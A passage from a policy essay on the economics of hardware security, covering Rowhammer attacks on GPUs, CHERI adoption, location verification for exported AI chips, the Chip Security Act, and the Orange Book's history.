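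Hastings and Sethumadhavan hoped in 2020 that this might end the problem, but that now looks less likely. *JENGA* (2026) notes that memory becomes more vulnerable as cells shrink, and that researchers have found more ways to disturb them. It also describes how attackers can disrupt the timing of a system that must respond on schedule by exploiting defences that count memory accesses.

### The doctrine of shared burdens

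Hastings and Sethumadhavan draw a "doctrine of shared burdens" from this history. Security always places a burden on somebody, and they want four groups to share it. Vendors should test their products and give up some speed for safety. Users should install updates and leave protections switched on. Authorities (governments or trade bodies) should set rules and enforce them. Attackers should face defences that take substantial resources to overcome, and a real risk of punishment. Older approaches tended to rely on one group, for instance by telling users to manage their own risks.

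The doctrine doesn't set the size of each group's share. Sharing also isn't always desirable. If one company can fix a flaw far more cheaply than anyone else, it makes sense for that company to do all the work, even if others help pay for it.

Processor designers had no trade body like JEDEC that could get them all to act together on two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown. Fast processors guess what a program will do next and start on it early. Spectre exploits those guesses to read secret data. In 2020 the only complete defence was to turn the guessing off, which would make chips much slower, and no designer wanted to be the only one with a slower chip.

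Meltdown, by contrast, affected Intel's processors but not those of AMD, its main rival in PCs and servers. The flaw was very widely reported, so customers knew they could avoid it by switching. Operating system makers first released fixes that slowed customers' machines, but by late 2018 Intel was announcing processors with a fix built into the hardware.

| Flaw | Who could fix it | Pressure to act | Position in 2020 |
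|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | Makers of memory and of controllers | A standards body that included large customers | Second standard defence just released |
| Spectre | Each processor designer, for its own chips | Little, since rivals had the same flaw | No complete fix at a tolerable cost |
| Meltdown | Mainly Intel | A rival without the flaw, and heavy publicity | Fixed in Intel's newer chips |

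The comparison supports the idea that competition can fix a flaw if customers know about it and have an alternative. But Meltdown was also easier to fix. Hastings and Sethumadhavan call it simply a bug, whereas Spectre exploits a technique that makes processors fast. Three cases are too few to tell how much of the difference came from incentives and how much from engineering. Customers also can't react to flaws they don't know about, and Intel knew about a later group of related flaws for more than a year before the public did.

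### Rowhammer on AI hardware

For a decade, Rowhammer research was mostly about the memory attached to ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the attack for the first time on an Nvidia GPU, the A6000 workstation model, which uses GDDR6 graphics memory. Flipping bits in that memory cut one AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to The Hacker News (2025).

TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported that Nvidia responded by advising customers to switch on error correction. On an A6000, error correction can slow a running AI model by up to 10%. As in 2014, the first remedy put the burden of a hardware weakness on customers. The Hacker News reported that newer chips such as the H100 were not affected, because they have error correction built into the memory.

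Three more attacks on GPUs followed, all of which gave the attacker wider control of the computer. *GPUThor* (2026) then defeated error correction by causing more flips than it can repair. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported that the researchers had used the technique to take full control of the host machine. Error correction had stopped GPUHammer and one of the later attacks, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that runs shared computing for scientists. Nvidia had spent a year telling people that error correction was the solution, as Amir (2026) pointed out in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. Customers who accepted the slowdown in July 2025 were protected from the published attacks for about thirteen months.

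The GPUThor attack works on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, but the leading data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, so it doesn't prove that an attacker could do the same to an H100 or its successors. Still, both types of memory are DRAM, which is generally vulnerable to Rowhammer, and Nvidia can't remove that weakness without the memory makers. Agreeing on a fix should be easier for accelerators than for PCs, because only three companies make high-bandwidth memory and a few cloud companies buy most of the accelerators.

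### CHERI and the wait for someone to go first

CHERI adds bounds to each pointer, which could remove a large source of attacks, since memory errors account for around 70% of the software vulnerabilities that companies report. But the bounds double the pointer's length, and software companies have to recompile their programs for the new chips and rewrite any code that breaks CHERI's stricter rules.

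Chipmakers don't want to build a processor that has no software, and software companies don't want to write for a processor that doesn't exist. Customers could break the deadlock by ordering such a processor, but most don't know about the risk. "The market is not asking for it and the vendors are not producing it," said Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in Infosecurity Magazine's *CHERI Security Hardware Program Essential to UK Security, Says Government*.

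A company may hold back even when it thinks each of the others will probably invest. Suppose a chipmaker would spend $40 million on a new processor and bring in $100 million if everyone else it depends on also invested, but nothing otherwise. It should go ahead if it thinks the chance that they all invest is above 40%. If it depends on one software company that is 70% likely to invest, it builds the chip. If it also needs a maker of programming tools and a first customer, each independently 70% likely to commit, the chance that all three commit is only 34%, and it doesn't build the chip. A government grant that paid half the cost would lower the threshold to 20%, and the chipmaker would go ahead.

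The companies also lack evidence about costs, since few people have used the technology for long. The UK's defence laboratory tried to supply some by giving 15 teams a CHERI computer for up to 12 months. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) reports that most teams got their software working to some extent, and that one adapted a library of about 217,000 lines by adding or changing only 49 lines. But the line count understates the effort, because finding which lines to change sometimes took a long time. Teams struggled with missing tools and outdated instructions, and many had to reduce the scope of their projects.

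The software also ran more slowly, and one communications program lost up to 35% of its throughput. Faily could not tell how much of the slowdown came from CHERI and how much from the experimental chip. He also disputes the claim that CHERI would stop most serious flaws, because with its default settings it appears to address only two of the ten most important types of software weakness.

### The British attempt to break the deadlock

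In 2019 the UK government launched a programme called Digital Security by Design. It put in £70 million and expected at least £117 million from industry. The plan was to fund hardware and software at the same time. The chip designer Arm would build a prototype CHERI processor and computer board, called Morello, while grants would help universities and companies write software for it. If the design worked, Arm might include CHERI in its standard processors, and phone makers would then bring it to a mass market.

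Arm delivered the board, but the phone makers weren't interested enough to order a commercial version. *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), found that the remaining barriers were "largely economic". CHERI would compete for space on the chip with features that consumers cared about more. A company such as Google or Apple might also need thousands or even millions of engineering hours to adapt its software.

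DSIT saw better prospects for small chips in industrial controls and connected devices, which are cheaper to design and often have little existing software to adapt. It also saw some potential in defence, where the government is the customer, and in cars and telecoms equipment, where products change slowly. The five sectors it assessed did not include data centres. Its conclusions rest mainly on interviews because only 22 people gave usable answers to its survey.

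The programme had attracted £238 million from private companies by the time the consultancy RSM evaluated it for UKRI, the UK's research funding agency (*Final Impact Evaluation Report*, 2025), but no product based on the technology was on the market. RSM thought the technology was unlikely to reach phones in the medium term and expected it to appear in small chips first.

By then the government had turned to finding buyers. DSIT's *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025) describes an offer of up to £3 million to companies developing CHERI chips with immediate commercial relevance. It also describes a planned contract, worth up to £1.5 million, for a partner to find the first customers, agree what they would need before adopting CHERI and help remove the obstacles. The contract would be worth at most about 2% of what the government had originally set aside for the programme.

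The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most use of CHERI was still in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. Software was improving quickly, but there were few production chips and little commercial demand. The Alliance exists to promote CHERI, so it has little reason to understate its progress. Finney's *CHERI Adoption Programme* (2026), which reports interim findings from the same government-funded project as the assessment, lists silicon first among five obstacles, including the lack of chips that can run Linux. This matters for data centres because most AI servers run Linux.

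### Did the programme succeed?

The programme produced a working processor that no company had been willing to develop alone. It attracted twice as much private investment as its target, and also beat its targets for jobs and postgraduate degrees. It seems to have encouraged companies to continue the work with their own money. Microsoft announced a version of CHERI for small chips in 2022, and the processor company Codasip introduced a commercial design in 2023. A start-up, SCI Semiconductor, was founded to sell chips based on Microsoft's work. New kinds of processor take many years to spread, so an evaluation in 2025 may have come too early to judge adoption.

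Critics can reply that the programme aimed to overcome a market failure, and that six years later there was still hardly a market. The programme missed its target of having 200 companies evaluate the board positively. It also had no measurable effect on cyberattacks, because nobody was using the technology in a finished product.

The investment figure may overstate the programme's effect. About £102 million of it came mainly from Arm, to develop the board. Companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon spent another £132 million on their own related work, and some of them might have done so anyway. UKRI and RSM decided at the outset that they couldn't construct a comparison group, so the evaluation can't show what would have happened without the programme. The US defence research agency DARPA had also funded CHERI since 2010, so it's even harder to tell how much credit the British programme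 deserves.

The programme succeeded as research, but the evidence that it created demand is weak. If the companies had only been waiting for each other, a proven design and a growing stock of software should have brought in some large orders. Arm, Google, Apple and Microsoft all knew about CHERI, yet DSIT found no phone maker willing to pay for a commercial Arm processor. The companies were waiting for each other, but the underlying problem was that few customers wanted to pay.

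CHERI may reach AI hardware through the small security processor that guards an accelerator's keys. A CHERI design for small chips would suit this processor better than it would suit the accelerator's main computing circuits. The processor has little legacy software compared with a phone, and one vendor controls all of it. No accelerator maker appears to have announced plans to use CHERI this way.

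### What a grant can buy

Public funding of design costs works best when the design is the main obstacle. In the running example, designing the protection costs $200 million, and the vendor earns $90 million by selling it as an option that 2% of buyers choose. A $110 million grant would let the vendor break even, so it might build the feature. But 98% of the chips would still lack it, so taxpayers would spend $110 million to prevent $15 million in harm to outsiders.

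The grant looks better if the vendor can reuse the design in the next generation of chips at no extra cost and sell the same number of options again.

| | Used for one generation | Used for two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's earnings before design costs | $90m | $180m |
| Cost of design | $200m | $200m |
| Grant needed to break even | $110m | $20m |
| Harm spared to outsiders | $15m | $30m |
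| Society's result | −$95m | +$10m |

With two generations, the vendor is only $20 million short and outsiders gain $30 million, so the grant is worth paying. Sharing the design between vendors would have a similar effect, which is a good reason for governments to require that designs they fund be open. Microsoft's small CHERI processor is already open source, and other companies have built on it.

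A government could also subsidise the protection on every chip. If the vendor couldn't raise its price, this would cost $700 million and leave society $150 million better off. But taxes discourage some work and investment, and the gain would disappear if this did more than about 21 cents of damage to the economy for each dollar raised. The government would also have to pay to fit the protection to every new generation of chips, whereas it would pay for a design only once.

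Even a grant for the full $200 million wouldn't lead the vendor to protect every chip. The vendor would earn $90 million from selling the protection as an option, while fitting it to all 5 million chips would cost $500 million. To make as much from protecting every chip, the vendor would have to raise the price of each by $118 without losing sales, but 98% of its buyers see no value in the feature.

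## Location checks and other features that buyers would rather not have

Phone makers declined to pay for CHERI, but they would have had little reason to object to it if it had been free and had not slowed their phones. Some owners of AI chips, however, would pay to avoid a location check. The check benefits the government that restricts exports and the people it is trying to protect. The owner has to run extra software and reveal something about its business, and an owner that plans to resell the chips in a forbidden country could lose the sale.

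Suppose the protection in the running example is a location check that would spare outsiders the same $150 in harm per chip if it worked perfectly. No buyer values it, so the $100 million benefit to buyers disappears. The result then depends on whether the vendor has to design new circuits or can reuse the keys and security processor it built for confidential computing.

| | New circuits | Reused parts |
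|---|---|---|
| Harm spared to outsiders | $750m | $750m |
| Cost of design and fitting | $700m | $150m |
| Society's gain | $50m | $600m |
| Burden on buyers that would cancel the gain | $10 per chip | $120 per chip |
| Share of the harm the check must prevent to cover its cost | 93% | 20% |

A location check that needs new circuits would be worth its cost only if it almost never failed and buyers barely minded it, but one that reuses parts could miss three-quarters of the harm and still be worthwhile.

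If the vendor earns $20,000 on each chip, losing 0.75% of its sales would cost it $750 million, as much as a perfect location check would save outsiders. Some of the lost customers might be smugglers, but the vendor earns as much on a chip that ends up in China as on one that stays in Malaysia.

### Timing a chip's reply

GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular alternative, which is to time the chip's signed reply to a challenge from a trusted "landmark" server. The challenge should be a random number so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

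No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds and the chip needs at least p of those to sign it, the chip's distance in kilometres is at most

300 × (t − p) / 2.

The formula divides by two because the message has to travel both ways.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is in Singapore. The reply takes 5 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 1 of those to sign it. That leaves at most 4 milliseconds for the signal to travel there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the landmark. Hainan, the island province at China's southern tip, is about 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take more than 14 milliseconds, so the chip isn't in China.

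The limit is loose, since the chip in this example is actually about 25 km from the landmark. The delay overstates the distance because light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, cables don't run in straight lines, and network equipment delays messages. Every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 150 km to the limit. The limit also gives no direction, so the chip could be anywhere in a circle that includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. More landmarks would narrow the area.

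Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That margin corresponds to only a fifth of a millisecond of delay, but it is too wide to show which side of the Singapore–Malaysia border a chip is on. The method works best far from forbidden territory. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so even with a landmark in the city, the check could prove that a chip there was outside China only if the delay, minus the signing time, was less than a millisecond.

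An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy. The main way to cheat is to extract the chip's private key and install it on an ordinary computer near the landmark, which can then answer while the chip is used elsewhere. The check also can't show who is using the chip, and a Chinese company could rent it over the internet without moving it.

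None of this looks expensive. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that the landmarks would require 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. That is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or at most $2.50 a year for each of the 5 million chips in the running example. Research by IAPS staff suggests that updating the chips' firmware might cost less than $1 million. Officials would also have to follow up suspicious results, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, has few people to spare.

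### How Nvidia came to build a location tool

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Later that year a *Financial Times* investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. By then US lawmakers wanted Nvidia to track its chips, and the Chinese authorities suspected that it already could. Nvidia responded to the Chinese concerns by stating that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors and arguing that both were bad ideas.

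In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that could show where a customer's GPUs were. Customers had to opt in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way to watch for overheating, power spikes and failing parts. It also repeated that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. Because the tool was optional software, Nvidia could offer it to Washington as an answer to smuggling without withdrawing its assurance to customers.

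The product is now called Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia gives it away. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes a May 2026 blog post in which Nvidia promoted it as a way for customers to see all their GPUs on a map, monitor their health and check their integrity. Nvidia also published the code that runs on customers' machines so that operators can see what data it collects, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*.

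Building location checks into a tool that predicts chip failures is a sensible way to spread a feature that buyers don't want for its own sake. A data-centre operator may not care about export controls, but it wants to know which of its chips are about to fail. Once it has installed the tool for that reason, checking location costs it almost nothing extra.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (specialised companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips covered, or explain what would happen to a company that refused.

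Customers did not ask for this change. Nvidia announced it three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate about smuggling, while Congress was preparing to legislate. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the new programme as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the hearing, with regret, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

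### Why an optional check misses the smuggler

An owner who plans to move chips to a forbidden country won't install the tool. Suppose smugglers buy 50,000 of the vendor's 5 million chips, and honest owners install the tool on 2% of the rest. Smugglers then own about 1% of the unmonitored chips, roughly the same share as if the tool didn't exist, and an inspector who visits an owner of unmonitored chips will almost always find nothing wrong.

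If honest owners install the voluntary monitoring tool on 98% of their chips, smugglers own about a third of the chips that remain unmonitored, which gives inspectors a short list worth checking. The tool can therefore expose smugglers who don't use it, provided that nearly everyone else does. Its health monitoring gives honest owners a reason to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia has added another reason by making official partner status for Southeast Asian cloud companies depend on joining a monitoring programme.

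Requiring the tool for neoclouds goes further, but smugglers often operate through companies that don't expect to stay in business. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Such a company would readily agree to install the tool. The chips would then stop reporting, which is useful to know, but the company might be gone by the time an investigator arrived.

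The case that brought Huang to Congress shows another gap. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is under US investigation for smuggling GPUs into China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible supplier was the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker, which a rule for neoclouds outside the United States would not cover. The rule could catch the chips once they reached Megaspeed, but only if Megaspeed installed the tool.

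Older chips are a further problem. Researchers have demonstrated delay checks on the H100, which has the necessary key. But according to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation that works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

### The Chip Security Act

A legal mandate would take the decision away from both the vendor and the buyer. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. The act would have given chipmakers 180 days after it became law to add location verification to the advanced chips they exported. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification.

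In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0. Several changes made it easier for industry to accept:

| | Bills of May 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| What must protect the chip | Location verification, by a method the bill leaves open | A "chip security mechanism" in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one |
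| Ways to comply | Tracking of the chip | Timed signals, periodic inspections or inventories, statements by companies |

The Commerce Department would decide which mechanism to require. A timed signal is one option among several, so the law might lead to no technical checks at all. The committee's version also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. Vendors therefore wouldn't have to invent anything, but they would also gain nothing by developing a stronger check beforehand.

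Rehman (2026), a writer without legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. An owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors turn up at short notice. This is a fair criticism, and timed signals have an advantage here because a server can send one at any hour for almost nothing. They work better combined with physical inspections, which can reveal that someone has opened a chip or copied its key.

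The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 senior senators put it into a package of amendments to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, described significant tech industry opposition to all three bills. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China also objected.

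On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. On 5 December McGuire thought Congress was likely to pass the three bills by the end of the year.

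### What the industry says in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, has opposed the bill throughout. In July 2025 the association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association described the mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

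Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November 2026. He said that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster acknowledged that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to questions about it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

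Both statements could be true. The association represents many companies, some of which may lack the keys that Nvidia already builds into its chips. A vendor could also comply with the committee's version through inspections, which nobody thinks are impossible. But Foster's account fits what Nvidia did a few weeks later, when it required a large group of customers to use its own tool.

Timing is also disputed. Critics of the original 180-day deadline argued that a major change to a chip's architecture takes two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, replied that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in the processor. IAPS thinks a rollout could take as little as six months. If a firmware update is enough, there is no need to wait for a new chip.

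The disagreement shows a general problem with mandates on chipmakers. A regulator has to ask the industry what is feasible, and a company that expects to lose money from a mandate has good reason to stress the difficulties. Congress could rely less on the industry's answers by paying for independent demonstrations, like those on the H100.

### The case against compulsory checks

Any feature that lets an outsider query a chip might give attackers a way in. The risk depends on what the feature can do. A chip that only signs a challenge discloses little, because someone who forged a challenge would learn only the chip's approximate location. A tool that collects detailed readings from thousands of GPUs is a more attractive target, since it could reveal how busy a company's data centres are. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a system that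 verifies the licence before the chip can connect. An attacker who broke into such a system might be able to stop whole data centres. Nvidia's warnings about kill switches would apply far more to this licensing system than to a timed signal.

Lennart Heim, who researches AI computing policy, has broader doubts about hardware mechanisms, because a skilled attacker may defeat them and features in new chips don't affect the many older chips already in use. He has also stressed that governments can achieve some of the same goals in other ways, such as by making cloud companies check who their customers are. Location checks partly avoid the problem of old chips because they can use keys already in the chips. The extraction of keys from Intel servers showed that skilled attackers are a real danger. But customer checks can also fail. According to McGuire, Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth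 of chips without a licence because it was a Singaporean company on paper.

Foreign buyers may also come to distrust American chips. A government that worries about US surveillance might see a location check as a first step toward it, regardless of what the check can do, and buy from Huawei instead. Transformer reports this argument but notes that Huawei and other Chinese suppliers remain far behind in quality and scale. The objection is therefore stronger in the long run than it is today. Nvidia can also replace any buyers it loses as long as it can sell every chip it makes.

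If buyers leave, a rival may gain some of the lost profit, so not all of it is a loss to society. But if the rival is Chinese, the United States loses both the sale and the ability to check where the chips go. The mandate would then move the harm rather than prevent it. There seems to be no good estimate of how many buyers would leave, and the companies best placed to make one have a stake in the answer.

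### Location checks as a way into export markets

Supporters, including O'Gara and colleagues, reply that location checks could increase exports by letting governments relax export controls. Lucid Computing, a start-up that sells location verification for AI chips, has made a similar argument, but its support is weak evidence because it would gain business from a mandate.

The US export rules issued on 16 November 2026 provide a better test. Companies now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" and that he worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped his customers get approval, "by all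 means, we're going to do it".

The licence gives the buyer a private reason to want the location check. Suppose a buyer would gain $5,000 from each chip it could import, and that installing the check raised its chance of getting a licence from 50% to 80%. The check would then be worth an expected $1,500 per chip to the buyer, far more than the $30 it would cost with reused parts. Buyers would start asking for a feature they had resisted, without any direct mandate on the chipmaker.

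This works only if the government treats verified chips more favourably. If it asks for the check and still refuses the licence, buyers bear the burden and get nothing in return. They also want the licence more than the security, like the firms that told Tomlinson and colleagues they bought secure hardware for compliance. Buyers will tend to choose the cheapest check that satisfies the regulator, so the regulator has to know which checks work.

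One executive's answer can't show how a whole market would react, and his company sells chips rather than running them. A data-centre operator with secrets to keep might be less willing. Still, the example suggests that buyers' opposition depends a good deal on what they get in exchange.

### Reporting how much computing a chip has done

An inspector who knows where chips are can also estimate roughly how much computing their owner can do with them. A chip comparable to the H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so a site with 10,000 of them can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. A larger training run there would take longer. But the inspector can't tell from this limit whether the owner spent the month training one large model or answering millions of customers' questions.

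More detailed reporting would distinguish the two. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would take fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that they matched the record. If a secret run used a share f of the chips, the chance that a sample of n chips would include at least one of them is

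1 − (1 − f)^n.

A secret run that used 1% of the chips would show up in a sample of 300 chips about 95% of the time. Inspectors would not have to examine most of the chips, but they would need a complete list of them, since an owner could use unlisted chips for the run.

Buyers have even less reason to want a chip that records training runs than one that checks its location. The records could reveal a laboratory's methods. A laboratory might agree to report its training runs if its rivals had to as well, because it could then keep to a limit on training without fearing that others were breaking it. But no laboratory would gain by paying for the feature in its own chips alone.

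Somebody else would therefore have to pay for at least part of the work, and the natural payer depends on the part. Governments have a strong case for funding the design, since every vendor could use it. The cost of fitting the meter to each chip grows with sales. A mandate would put that cost on vendors, who would pass much of it on to buyers. Even the full $140 per chip from the running example is less than 0.5% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator, so the direct cost is unlikely to change many decisions, though the buyer's loss of privacy could matter more.

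The public would pay for inspectors and the computers they use to check reports, as it does for nuclear inspections. Tapping a data centre's network instead of changing its chips would shift more of the cost to the site or the inspectorate, and it could cover accelerators that are already running. A meter built into the chip would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that it would not be in wide use before 2032, even if designers started now.

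## Government purchasing as a source of demand

An export licence can give buyers a reason to want a protection they would otherwise avoid. A government can also create demand more directly, by buying protected chips itself. A *procurement mandate* limits a government to buying products with a stated feature or certificate. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) discuss four market mechanisms for governing AI: procurement, insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence. They don't claim that market forces alone can protect the public.

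### What a mandate changes for the vendor

In the running example, the vendor doesn't build the option because buyers of only 2% of the chips want it. Suppose a mandate requires government agencies that buy another 2.5% of the chips to pay the same $1,000 per chip for the option. The vendor now earns $202.5 million from 225,000 protected chips, just enough to cover the $200 million design, so it builds the option, though more than 95% of the chips still lack it.

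The mandate's value to society depends on how much the protection benefits the agencies, which pay $125 million for it. If the protection is worth $125 million to them, society is $36 million better off. If they gain nothing and buy it only to support the market, society loses $89 million, because the 225,000 protected chips prevent only $34 million in harm to outsiders. The mandate breaks even if the agencies gain about $710 per chip, so it makes most sense for protections that the government needs for its own work.

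Agencies have much more bargaining power if they refuse to buy the chip without the protection. If the vendor earns $20,000 on each chip, keeping an order of about 10,000 chips, or 0.2% of its sales, would justify paying the full cost of designing the protection. But an agency that needs computers this year will be tempted to waive the rule, and a vendor with a waiting list would lose little by giving up the order.

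Other customers would get the protection if making one version of the chip were cheaper for the vendor than making two. Adding it to the other 4,775,000 chips would cost $478 million at $100 each, $96 million at $20 each if the vendor could reuse existing parts, and less than $5 million at $1 each. A vendor might well spend $5 million to avoid managing a second version, but is very unlikely to spend $478 million. It would also lose the $1,000 premium, because customers would not pay extra for a feature included in every chip.

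### The Orange Book

The US Defense Department tried to create a market for secure computers in the 1980s. Users had begun to share computers in the 1960s, and the armed forces needed to stop those with low clearances from reading Top Secret files. No existing system could do this reliably. In 1972, an expert panel told the Air Force that the resulting inefficiencies cost it $100 million a year (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*).

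At first the US Department of Defense paid contractors to develop secure systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, an official in the office of the Secretary of Defense, pushed instead for computer makers to build security into their normal products and for a government centre to grade the results. His plan depended on makers selling the same products to all customers, rather than producing a special version for defence.

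The US Department of Defense published its criteria for grading computer security in August 1983, in a document that became known as the Orange Book. The lowest grade, D, was for products with minimal protection. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives the number of evaluations in the higher classes, including repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | What the system had to do | Evaluations to 1990 | Evaluations 1991–98 |
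|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Let users control access to their own files | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | Also hold individual users to account, with a record of what they did | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | Also enforce labels such as "Secret", whatever the users wanted | 4 | 24 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | Also meet stricter demands on design, including mathematical proof at A1 | 3 | 12 |

The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), carried out the evaluations. Its staff expected manufacturers to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, which they called "training wheels", and then move up as demand grew.

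### Two secure systems that few people bought

Digital Equipment Corporation set out to build a security kernel for its VAX computers that would earn an A1 rating. A security kernel is a small core of the operating system that checks every attempt to use data. Digital judged the project feasible in 1982 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full field tests outside the company began only in late 1989. The tests went very well and the developers were confident of the rating, but Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

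Steven Lipner, the manager responsible for Digital's VAX security kernel, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that cancelling it made more sense than selling it at a loss. US export controls on systems in the two highest security classes would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies. The VAX model it ran on had become slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and the kernel didn't support Ethernet networks. Many customers had also moved from shared computers to individual workstations. Digital knew how to fix the technical problems but doubted that sales would ever repay the cost.

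Some of the VAX team thought there were enough potential customers. Lipner both made the decision and later wrote the history of the Orange Book, so his view of the market may not be impartial. But other companies reached similar conclusions. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system in the mid-1980s, then gave it to a security consultancy rather than keep selling it.

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, or SCOMP, was the first product to earn an A1 rating, but the original version sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell moved the system to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, the next class down. If a B3 system could find 100 buyers, the profit from at most five more would have had to pay for all the extra mathematical proof that A1 required, so Honeywell settled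 for B3.

### Why the government didn't buy more

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle that kept sales of secure systems low. Evaluation could take years, and Blacker, an A1 system for the military's data network, spent five years in it. By the time a secure product went on sale, it was expensive and out of date. Officials would ask for strong security when they invited bids, then waive or weaken the requirement and buy something cheaper and newer. Low sales kept the price of secure systems high, so the next official had the same reason to waive the requirement.

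Manufacturers also couldn't be sure what they had to build. A 1982 draft of the criteria named RACF, an IBM security product, as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 the evaluators gave it only C1. Discussion at the time centred on RACF's failure to guarantee that new files contained no leftover data from deleted ones, a safeguard that IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. Evaluators later insisted on extensive design documents even for C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required little design documentation, so manufacturers hired people to write documents that their own developers didn't use.

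Even with a faster process, few customers would have wanted what the upper classes required. Companies had no equivalent of military clearances and little use for labels. Banks worried more about someone altering their records than reading them. Even the Navy, in an experiment, found an email system built on the standard military security model almost unusable.

### "C2 by '92"

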